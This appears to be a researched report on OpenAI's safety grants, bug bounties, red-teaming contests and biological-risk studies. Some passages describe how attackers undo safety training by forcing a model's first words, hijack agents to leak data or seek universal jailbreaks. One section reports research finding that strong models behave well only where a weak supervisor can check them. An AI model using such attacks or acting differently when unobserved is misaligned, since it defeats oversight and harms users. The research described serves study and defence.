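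OpenAI gained from the program in other ways. Projects run on credits taught researchers and startups to build on its models, and some explored uses it could later sell. During the first year, OpenAI gave many security professionals free ChatGPT Plus accounts, which it described as an opportunity to increase the use of AI in cyber defense. It then extended the offer to its products for teams and companies, starting with a research and education network in Uganda.

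The March 2025 update brought the program closer to OpenAI's own concerns. The company asked for proposals on protecting private training data and defending AI agents, which can take actions on a user's behalf, as well as on repairing software and detecting intruders. OpenAI had recently released agents of its own and needed to protect them. It also introduced microgrants, made up entirely of API credits, to let researchers try out ideas quickly.

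### From research grants to subsidized access

In 2026 the sums became much larger and the purpose changed.

| Date | Commitment | Form of support | Intended recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $1 million | Cash, API credits or equivalents | People with a defensive project |
| March 2025 | No new total | Grants, plus microgrants in API credits | Researchers, including those with early ideas |
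| February 2026 | $10 million | API credits | Teams with a record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities |
| September 2026 | $1 billion | Subsidized access, training and technical support | Utilities, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source projects |

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the $10 million in credits and a system for giving vetted defenders more capable or less restricted models. OpenAI explained that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from the code's owner or from a criminal, and that blocking such requests had hindered legitimate work. The entry *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program* in Grantable's grant directory reproduces a note in which OpenAI described the program's new focus as "large-scale deployment of our models".

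The first recipients were the security companies Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names them but does not give the size of their awards. OpenAI expected participants in Trusted Access to help it learn from real-world use and improve its safety systems.

Socket looks for malicious code in the free software packages that programmers add to their own products. Gooding (2026), in *Socket Selected for OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program*, explains that the company runs OpenAI's models inside its commercial detection system. The system had identified a malicious package in an attack on Axios, a widely used programming library, within six minutes of the package's publication. Socket reported this detection when it announced the grant, so the new credits almost certainly did not produce it. Gooding adds that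 Socket had invested in the approach before the programs existed. Semgrep also already had a product that combined AI reasoning with fixed rules (Semgrep, 2026).

These credits went to established companies applying OpenAI's models to their existing business, so they were much closer to a subsidy for using a product than to a research grant. They can still protect many people, since a single malicious package may reach thousands of programs.

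The same is true of OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), a commitment a thousand times the size of the original fund. Daybreak is OpenAI's line of cybersecurity models and products. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, and the company wants recipients to use it within six months. Once the credit is gone, a water utility that relies on Daybreak may have to pay for it or look for another subsidy.

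Applicants to the 2023 fund had to propose a project and explain how they would share the results. Organizations requesting support through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* describe what they protect and how the credits would help them find and fix vulnerabilities. Poorly funded utilities may well need working defenses more than another research paper, and Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also help train state and local defenders. But Axios noted that many of these organizations also lack workers who understand the physical systems they protect, a shortage that access to a model doesn't fix.

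## 2023–2026: the $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants and what they produced

OpenAI announced the Superalignment Fast Grants on December 14, 2023, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, to fund outside research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The program had ten times the budget of the original cybersecurity fund and a more speculative purpose. Five months after the announcement, OpenAI dissolved the team that had created the program.

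### The problem of supervising a more capable system

Alignment means making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. In 2023 OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. The method depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI's announcement of the program, gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Nobody could reliably judge whether the code was safe to run, so people might reward code that only looked safe.

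OpenAI had formed the Superalignment team in July 2023 to solve this problem within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

OpenAI named three main research directions in the grant announcement. Weak-to-strong generalization concerns what a capable model learns from a less capable, error-prone supervisor. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and might one day make an AI lie detector possible. Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems. OpenAI also welcomed proposals on other topics, such as whether a model's chain of thought accurately reflects how it reached its answer.

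### What OpenAI offered and asked for

Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was especially excited to bring new people into the field. OpenAI promised to answer applicants within four weeks of the February 18, 2024 deadline.

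OpenAI placed light conditions on the grants. It asked for a brief email every quarter and expected grantees to make their results public at the end of the grant. It generally intended money for universities to be a "gift", their term for funding that gives the donor few rights over the work. It also capped university overhead at 10% of direct costs. American research universities usually charge far more than that on federal grants, so more of each dollar went to the research.

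Grantees would also join a Slack workspace with OpenAI researchers and others in the field, and OpenAI planned to hold office hours where grantees could discuss their work. A newcomer could learn a lot this way. OpenAI's researchers would hear about results early, and grantees might shift toward the questions those researchers cared about. The announcement did not mention access to unreleased models.

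### The weak-to-strong experiment

On the day it launched the grants, the Superalignment team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which showed outsiders what kind of research it had in mind. Nobody could yet study people supervising a superhuman system, so Collin Burns and colleagues used a small AI model in place of the human supervisor.

The researchers trained a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2 from 2019, on a task with known correct answers. The weak model then labeled a new set of examples and got some of them wrong. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4, the strong model, on those flawed labels alone. They also fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4 on the correct answers to set an upper limit for comparison.

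Their main measure is the "performance gap recovered":

(strong model's score − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%. If GPT-4 learns from the supervisor's labels and scores 75%, it has recovered half the gap. If it scores 60%, it has done no better than its supervisor.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. It could outperform its supervisor because it had already learned much of what it needed in earlier training, and it used the labels mostly to identify which task to perform. But it could also learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes. To discourage this, the researchers changed the training so that GPT-4 could keep its confident answers when they differed from the labels. It then recovered close to 80% of the gap and performed somewhere between GPT-3 and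 GPT-3.5.

Results were much worse for reward modeling, a task closer to OpenAI's products. A reward model is the part of RLHF that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Strong reward models trained on a weak model's predictions usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This result is more worrying because a developer using RLHF on a superhuman model would depend on a reward model trained on imperfect human judgments.

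OpenAI acknowledged that the experiment differs from the real problem. Its summary, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, notes that future models may imitate human errors more easily than today's strong models imitate the errors of weak ones. GPT-4 was also trained on a great deal of human writing about tasks like these, whereas a superhuman model might have abilities that no human text describes.

### What other researchers made of it

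OpenAI released code for the experiment, and researchers elsewhere soon began studying the same question. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes the effect to training examples that contain both a simple pattern, which the weak model can recognize, and a harder one, which only the strong model can. The weak model labels these examples correctly using the simple pattern. The strong model can then learn the harder pattern from those labels and apply it to examples where the simple one is missing. The more such examples a dataset contains, the better the strong model should do. Developers can therefore look for these examples when they collect data, but the explanation also suggests that the method will fail when the two kinds of pattern rarely occur together.

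*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) raises a more serious objection. The researchers gave strong models two goals that could conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless, to test whether a model would behave well where its weak supervisor could check it and badly where the supervisor knew too little. They found this pattern in all their settings, and it grew stronger as the difference in ability increased. Adding a model of intermediate ability between the supervisor and the strong model helped only somewhat. The experiments measure where errors occur and don't establish that a model intended to mislead anyone, but they show that a good average score can hide failures in the cases a human supervisor couldn't check.

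Researchers were still working on the theory in October 2026, when *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* analyzed the effect in simplified neural networks. The line of research that OpenAI's experiment started has outlasted the team that ran it. The grants account for only part of this work. *Super(ficial)-alignment*, for instance, acknowledges the National Natural Science Foundation of China and a Beijing city program, not OpenAI. Some researchers apparently needed only a well-defined problem and published code to take up the work.

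### Who received the money

The number of applicants and an official list of grantees are hard to find, if OpenAI ever released them. The best public record is the OpenAI nonprofit's 2024 tax form, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, filed in November 2025. It includes 14 payments described as a "Superalignment Research Grant".

| Recipient | Amount paid in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
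| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan (two payments) | $272,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
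| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |

These payments total $4,927,000, slightly less than half of the announced $10 million. The average is about $352,000, roughly ten times the likely average in the cybersecurity program. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley together received almost 40% of the total. Every recipient except EleutherAI, a nonprofit group known for building open language models, is a university or graduate institute. The form doesn't list the researchers or their projects, and a single payment may cover several of them.

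The rest of the $10 million is harder to trace. The nonprofit reported no grants above $5,000 to individuals in the United States or to anyone abroad in 2024, although OpenAI had invited individuals to apply and hoped to pay students' computing funds directly to them. The company may have paid such recipients itself, and those payments would not appear on the nonprofit's return. Some fellowships may also have gone through universities. The payments to Cornell and Pennsylvania each exactly equal one fellowship, though that could be a coincidence. OpenAI could also have paid some grants after 2024, since it allowed for annual installments. The return therefore supports a minimum of $4.9 million, and it is unclear whether OpenAI paid out the full sum.

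Schmidt's share is also uncertain. A commenter on a forum post, *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, wrote without giving a source that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic organization. The tax records are compatible with this. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which compiles the nonprofit's returns, shows contributions of $1,611 in 2022, just over $5 million in 2023 and $4,433 in 2024. A $5 million gift from Schmidt would explain the jump in 2023, when the grants were announced, and would be close to the amount the nonprofit paid out in Superalignment grants in 2024. But the totals do not identify a donor, so this is a guess.

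In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk recorded shortly before the Fast Grants launched, Burns mentioned more than $2 million in prizes. According to a note with the recording, OpenAI dropped the prizes and moved the money to the Fast Grants. It is unclear from the note whether this money was part of the $10 million or an addition to it.

### Training on easy problems to solve hard ones

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which acknowledges the Fast Grants, proposes an alternative to OpenAI's own experiment. It starts from the observation that people can judge easy tasks reliably but can hardly judge hard ones at all. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and five other institutions, asked whether good supervision on easy tasks alone could improve a model on hard ones.

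The researchers used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. They gave their models worked solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, but only the questions from levels 4 and 5, as if no human could solve them. The models were two versions of Llemma, an open model for mathematics, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on 500 problems from all five levels.

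The idea was to train two models, a generator that writes solutions and an evaluator that scores them. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so an evaluator trained on easy problems might still give useful scores on hard ones. The researchers compared evaluators trained to judge each step of a solution, the final answer, or both.

The researchers had the generator write many solutions to each problem, then chose the answer by a vote in which solutions the evaluator scored higher counted for more. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the larger model solved 52.5% of the test problems. Its best result with a simple majority vote, which used 256 solutions and no evaluator, was 46.0%. The comparison isn't exact because the number of solutions differs, but the weighted vote also did clearly better when both methods used the same number, especially on the hard problems.

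They also used the evaluator as a source of rewards in reinforcement learning. With human supervision only on the easy problems, the smaller model reached 34.0%, which was better than it did after ordinary training on solutions from all five levels. Because less supervision could lead to a better result, Sun and colleagues decided not to use a measure like OpenAI's "performance gap recovered", which treats the score after training on all the correct answers as the maximum.

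The paper provides good evidence that an evaluator can be useful on problems harder than those it was trained on, but weaker evidence about superhuman systems. Level 5 problems are hard for most people but not for experts, and mathematics has definite answers that researchers can check. Many of the decisions people worry about, such as whether a plan is honest or a piece of research is safe to publish, can't be checked this way. The evaluator that judged both steps and final answers also did best on only one dataset and showed no significant advantage on others.

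This work probably didn't depend on the grant. The paper is dated March 2024, weeks after the application deadline, and OpenAI planned to pay grantees about a month after provisionally approving them. The researchers must have done most of the work before any money arrived. The grant may have paid for revisions or follow-up studies, or OpenAI may have awarded it to reward promising work already under way.

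### Safety training that covers only the first few words

Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda, both then at Princeton, acknowledged a Superalignment Fast Grant in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a June 2024 paper written with colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind. They looked for a weakness in how developers were making models safe.

The researchers wanted to know why people could undo safety training so easily. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When the researchers compared models before and after safety training, they found that the training had mostly changed the first few tokens of the answers to harmful requests. A trained model had learned to open with a phrase such as "I cannot". If an attacker forced it to begin with a few words of compliance instead, it often went on to give the harmful answer.

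As a remedy, the researchers trained the model on examples that start with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal, so that it learned to recover after a bad start. In tests on a version of Meta's Llama 2, this training reduced the success rate of attacks that supplied the opening words of the answer from about half to less than 5%. The researchers also proposed a way to limit how much later fine-tuning can change the first few tokens, because customers who fine-tune a model can remove its safeguards, sometimes by accident. The paper won an outstanding paper award in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

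The Princeton group's work is the clearer case of critical research done with OpenAI's money. It found a weakness in a type of training that OpenAI also used, and its advice on fine-tuning applied to a service that OpenAI sold. However, the group demonstrated the weakness on models from Meta and Google. Sun and colleagues likewise tested Llemma, although they trained it on worked solutions from GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Both groups needed to retrain their models, and the Princeton group also had to compare the probabilities a model assigned to each token before and after safety training. They could do this with downloaded models but not with GPT-4. The grants paid for research on methods like OpenAI's, but without deeper access the grantees could not easily check whether OpenAI's own models had the same faults.

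### The end of the Superalignment team

By the time the Princeton paper appeared, the team behind the grants no longer existed. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He had announced the grants in *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023), where he thanked Schmidt and wrote that he was excited to have "made this happen". Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it had dissolved the team and was moving the remaining members to other research groups.

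Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20%. They said the company's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more processors, even though the team never came close to using the promised amount.

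Altman replied to Leike that there was a lot more to do and that the company was committed to doing it. In August 2024 Altman described the 20% as a commitment to safety efforts across the entire company, a broader purpose than aligning superintelligence, for which OpenAI had promised the computing power in July 2023. OpenAI also had not explained how it would spread the 20% over four years. Even if the team had survived, outsiders could not have checked whether OpenAI kept the promise, because the company didn't publish how much computing power it had or how it divided it.

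The departures of Sutskever and Leike affected the grantees less than the team, because a university that had received its money as a gift could continue regardless of who worked at OpenAI. If OpenAI kept to its timetable, it had sent many of the payments by the time the two left. The nonprofit's tax return for 2024 shows that it paid millions of dollars that year, though it doesn't give payment dates. There is no public sign that OpenAI took any of the money back.

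The dissolution probably did more harm to the parts of the program that depended on individual staff. Grantees had been promised contact with OpenAI's researchers, and several of those who knew the program best had left. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, in the same month. John Schulman, the co-founder who took over much of OpenAI's alignment work, joined him there in August. For grants paid in annual installments, someone new would have had to review progress and approve the next payment. OpenAI does not appear to have reported how it handled this.

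OpenAI also appears not to have run a second round. It had written that it hoped to continue the student fellowship after the first year "if this goes well", but no later call for applications is easy to find. OpenAI has not given a reason. The departure of the program's sponsors inside the company is a more plausible explanation than a shortage of money. The nonprofit received almost no new contributions in 2024, but it still had about $14 million in net assets at the end of that year, and the company was raising billions of dollars from investors.

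### Newcomers, freedom and a single round

One reason to think the grants produced additional research is their size. If a doctoral student costs a university about $100,000 a year, the $4.9 million on the tax return would pay for about 49 student-years. Alignment was a small academic field in 2024, and few funders offered that much for it so quickly. The Princeton paper fits this case reasonably well because it appeared after the awards, the grant supported two of its leading researchers, and the result influenced how others think about safety training. But the group had other funding, and Qi had already published on how fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so some version of the study might well have happened anyway.

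It is harder to assess whether the grants drew new people into alignment, as OpenAI wanted. A researcher who switches to alignment because of a grant is strong evidence that the program made a difference, while one who already works on it may just have gained another funder. The tax return shows that much of the money went to well-known universities, but not whether the recipients were new to the field. To find out, someone would need to compare how many successful and rejected applicants were still working on alignment two years later. OpenAI had the application data for such a comparison but doesn't seem to have published one.

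The program gave researchers more independence than anything OpenAI had offered red teamers. OpenAI chose the broad directions and the winners, but grantees designed their own studies and were expected to publish. With this freedom, Sun and colleagues proposed a different way of framing OpenAI's central problem, and the Princeton group exposed a flaw in common industry practice. Neither result did much for OpenAI's next product release, beyond what its staff could learn from the published papers.

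A single round of grants was a poor way to build a field, however. A US doctorate usually takes five years or more, but the fellowship lasted one. A professor can hire a student with a one-time gift but needs more money to support the student through to graduation. Newcomers to alignment are the most vulnerable because they have no record in the field to show the next funder and can easily return to their previous subject.

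Other funders provided some continuity. Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024, started an AI safety program that awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which received over 800 applications in its first round and chose 60. The institute published both figures and a full list of recipients, so outsiders will be able to follow those researchers' later work, which they cannot do for the Fast Grants.

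## 2024–2026: credits, bounties and legal protection for researchers without a contract

Anyone with an ordinary account can try to make ChatGPT misbehave and publish what happens, without a testing contract or a grant. But the terms of use can forbid such tests. In March 2024 a group of researchers published an open letter asking OpenAI and other developers for a safe harbor, a promise not to suspend or sue people who do safety research in good faith.

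### Terms that forbid the test

Testing a model's safeguards means trying to get past them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the letter, found that the terms of leading AI companies prohibited this and didn't make clear when research was exempt. A company could close a violator's account or sue. In the United States, it might invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil suits over unauthorized access to a computer, or a copyright law against bypassing technical protections. As an example from generative AI, the paper cites the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

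Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, was the strictest and repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its system plagiarized existing images. OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, and researchers studied its models more than most other companies' models.

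The terms may have had a larger effect on research that nobody attempted. Some researchers chose milder problems than they would have liked or shared their findings only with close contacts. Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its access programs. These observations come from informal discussions among the 23 authors and their colleagues, so they show that the worry was real but not how common it was. They also leave out anyone who had given up on such research.

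### The safe harbor proposal

The proposal has two parts. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and would waive any terms that forbid their work. Under the technical safe harbor, it would promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalize their accounts and to restore any it suspends by mistake. Both would cover tests for every kind of output the company's usage policy prohibits.

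In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or independent reviewers could hear appeals from people who had lost their accounts, so that the company would not be the sole judge of whether someone had acted in good faith. In one version, researchers would register their plans beforehand so that the company could check suspicious accounts against those plans.

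Longpre and colleagues respond to the concern that criminals could pose as researchers by arguing that protection depends on what people do, and that anyone who breaks the disclosure rules loses it. They acknowledge that the balance between wider testing and misuse needs more study. A company can promise not to sue, but it can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, and producing certain images is a crime in some places whatever the purpose.

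More than 350 people signed the letter, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). The journalist Lucas Mearian reported that they included professors at MIT and Ivy League universities and executives from Mozilla and the AI company Hugging Face. Several AI companies told the researchers behind the proposal that they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to.

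### What OpenAI changed

In late January 2024, after seeing a draft of the proposal but before the letter came out, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor for security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought that OpenAI had come closest of the seven companies they examined to offering a full legal safe harbor, though it was still unclear which activities the policy protected.

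OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the general rules in force since November 20, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". The company may grant exceptions to partners case by case, and users can appeal if they think it has made a mistake. The policies don't mention a safe harbor, so researchers can't tell from them whether the 2024 protection would apply.

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of five AI companies, including OpenAI, as they stood in November 2025. They concluded that the terms would prohibit research on breaching a model's safeguards, whether or not it was called red teaming. They also found no direct link for requesting the review that OpenAI requires for national security uses, which could be a problem for researchers with military funding. They propose a standard "Research Use"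 addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight.

Davidson's team studied the wording of the companies' terms but not their enforcement, and many academics publish attacks on commercial models. But Klyman and colleagues argue that much of this work comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies, and that less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk.

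A company could remove much of this uncertainty without a new law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that developers publish explicit permission to test, open reporting channels for a wide range of harms, and promise not to retaliate against people who find flaws. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, released a standard safe harbor for AI research that developers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). OpenAI has reporting channels and an appeals process, but its usage policies still give no general permission to test.

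### Research credits of up to $1,000

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives API credits to people studying the responsible use of AI, its risks and its effects on society. Applicants can request up to $1,000, which they must spend within 12 months on publicly available models. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and is especially interested in researchers with little money or institutional support. The *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits eligibility to nonprofits and to people affiliated with a university or other research organization.

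Researchers can propose their own questions, and the program page lists no NDA requirement. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes papers about its API, including those on weaknesses, bias and safety problems, and asks researchers to report any safety or security issue immediately. OpenAI warns that it may take "appropriate actions to protect our users" if a paper concerns security or misuse, but doesn't specify those actions.

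The program doesn't exempt recipients from the usage policies. OpenAI's suggested topics include how people could misuse its models and what kinds of red teaming might help, but a recipient who bypasses a safeguard to study this could still lose access. OpenAI tells researchers in this position to appeal through its help center.

A thousand dollars in credits can pay for a useful experiment with a cheap model, but not for anyone's time. The Superalignment program's student fellowship was worth $150,000. The number of credit recipients and a list of their papers are hard to find, so outsiders can't easily judge what the credits have produced. OpenAI has since made a much larger offer of free ChatGPT access for 100,000 academics, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. That program supports all kinds of scientific work, not just safety research.

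### The call for early access

Credits cover only models that are already public, but in December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for access to its next models before release. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* suggested that researchers build new tests for dangerous abilities or demonstrate, under controlled conditions, how a reasoning model might cause serious harm without further safeguards. OpenAI encouraged them to focus on harms that widely used models could not already cause.

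The call came close to combining the best of both arrangements by letting researchers study their own questions on an unreleased model. But it was brief, and applications closed on January 10, 2025. OpenAI said the program did not replace its formal safety testing. In the announcement, it did not mention pay, the number of places or the rules on publication. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a list of participants or a summary of what they found.

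### Bounties for flaws that OpenAI can fix

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, for security flaws in its products and systems. It offered $200 to $20,000 per flaw and raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025. By March 2026, the company had paid rewards for 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Participants must keep their findings confidential until OpenAI authorizes disclosure, typically within 90 days, according to a summary of the original rules in BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*. A similar delay is common in computer security, where it gives a company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it.

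The original bounty did not cover the models' behavior. Bugcrowd, which runs the program, explained that safety problems in a model are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). A programmer can fix a security hole in a login page in an afternoon, but reducing a model's tendency to give harmful advice may take months of research and retraining.

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). It rewards reports of attacks that let outsiders hijack AI agents, for example to leak a user's private data, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers leaks of confidential information about a model's reasoning and ways to evade account bans. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The technology news site DIGIT reported that flaws in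 the links between agents and other systems, such as email and databases, can also earn a reward.

The new program still excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI may reward other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy, so it still favors fixable bugs. A finding that a model gradually encourages a user's delusions over a long conversation would be harder to fit into this program than a data leak, even though it might matter more.

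### Prizes for defeating biological safeguards

OpenAI makes an exception for jailbreaks in private programs on particular dangers, especially biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would make the model answer all ten of OpenAI's questions on biological and chemical safety. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success.

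Applications were open for three weeks from late August 2025. OpenAI invited red teamers it already trusted and considered new applicants. The NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

OpenAI ran a similar challenge for GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, with five questions. In July, it made the challenge a permanent private program, doubled the top prize to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants describe their affiliation and experience, and those accepted must sign an NDA.

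The argument for secrecy is that publishing a weakness can help people exploit it, as Ahmad and colleagues warned in OpenAI's account of its red teaming. The danger is unusually clear here because a winning entry would contain both a way past the safeguards and the answers they were meant to block.

Klyman and colleagues argue that secrecy won't stop foreign adversaries from finding weaknesses, and that without widespread testing the public won't know those weaknesses exist. Longpre and colleagues add that others can't reproduce research when too little is shared, and that late disclosure of the most sensitive findings may leave the public uninformed. But they also accept a period of confidentiality, so the disagreement is partly about how long it should last. OpenAI's announcement of the GPT-5 challenge gave no end date for confidentiality.

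OpenAI has a strong case for keeping the prompts and answers secret, but a much weaker one for withholding the overall result. It could report how many people tried, how long they spent and whether anyone succeeded without revealing much to an attacker. No announcement of a winner for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 is easy to find. The safeguards may have held, or someone may have defeated them but be unable to say so.

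### The public contest on gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI released two models for download on August 5, 2025, and the same day launched a contest to find new vulnerabilities in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, with a prize fund of $500,000. Each team of up to five people had 21 days to submit one entry, according to Turkmenportal's *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD vulnerability search competition* (2025). Experts from OpenAI and other research laboratories would choose ten winners to receive $50,000 each.

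The contest drew over 5,900 participants and more than 600 teams, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). MCML, a German machine learning center, had a researcher on one of the top 20 teams, which studied weaknesses in safeguards that rely on a model's reasoning. Holistic AI, a company that sells software for overseeing AI systems, was one of the ten winners. The winning teams and those with honorable mentions presented their work at a closing workshop, according to *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* by ndurner, one of the prizewinners.

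Participants could run the model on their own computers, so OpenAI had no account to suspend. They could also choose which failures to look for. However, Weedon (2025) observed in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that the prizes were for previously unidentified vulnerabilities. Such a contest encourages people to search widely but gives them little reason to measure how often a known problem occurs or check whether a fix works.

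### What a bounty buys and what a credit leaves open

The biological bounty and the research credit are both open to people with no previous connection to OpenAI, but they differ on most of the four questions about independence.

| Question | Biological bounty | Research credit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the research question? | OpenAI | The researcher, within broad areas |
| What access did they have? | A released model, with permission to attempt the challenge | Publicly available models, under the usual policies |
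| Who paid? | OpenAI, if the attempt succeeded at least in part | OpenAI, in advance |
| Who decided what was published? | OpenAI, under an NDA | The researcher, though OpenAI may act on papers about misuse |

OpenAI pays a bounty only for a specified finding, which is efficient for the company but leaves participants with the risk of a failed search. A team could spend a month on the challenge, learn a good deal about why the safeguards work, and receive neither money nor a paper. A researcher with a credit can publish a negative result, which also helps people decide how far to trust the model.

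The permissions attached to each program matter as much as the money. OpenAI invites bounty hunters to attack its safeguards but forbids them to describe what happened. Credit recipients can write freely about their results but may lose their accounts if they attack the same safeguards without an invitation.

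## 2024–2026: Los Alamos and the measurement of biological risk

OpenAI's biological bounties pay people who get past a model's safeguards, but they don't show how much harm someone could do with the answers. Correct instructions may be of little use to a person who has never worked in a laboratory. OpenAI tried to measure this risk in 2024, first with a written test and then in a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the US government laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

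The partnership led to a published experiment with ten participants and to much larger agreements under which government scientists use OpenAI's models for their own research.

### Why written tests fall short

Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. They need the comparison because much dangerous information is already online, and a model that repeats it may add nothing.

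Most tests put written questions to the model and involve no human participants. Low scores used to be reassuring, since a model that knew less than a biologist probably couldn't guide a beginner. In early 2025, however, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Such a score is hard to interpret because experts write the questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, skills that people usually learn by practice and watching others, such as recognizing healthy cells by eye.

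*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, applied this point to o1-preview. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The final version of the model scored 81% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory work. Human experts with access to Google had scored about 79%, a figure OpenAI didn't report. A clear failure would have been good evidence that the model couldn't help a novice in the laboratory, but it did not clearly fail. Another objection was that OpenAI released the model while still developing a hands-on test.

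### The written study of January 2024

OpenAI's first large study of uplift tested human participants, but only on written tasks. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists, who had doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use the internet alone.

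Each participant answered five questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote the questions and based each on a different agent and process, so that nobody would learn a complete method. Its experts graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

| Average gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
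| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

GPT-4 didn't save the participants time or lead them to more original methods. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons, a standard precaution because one of many may look significant by chance. The gain in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had examined only that measure. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

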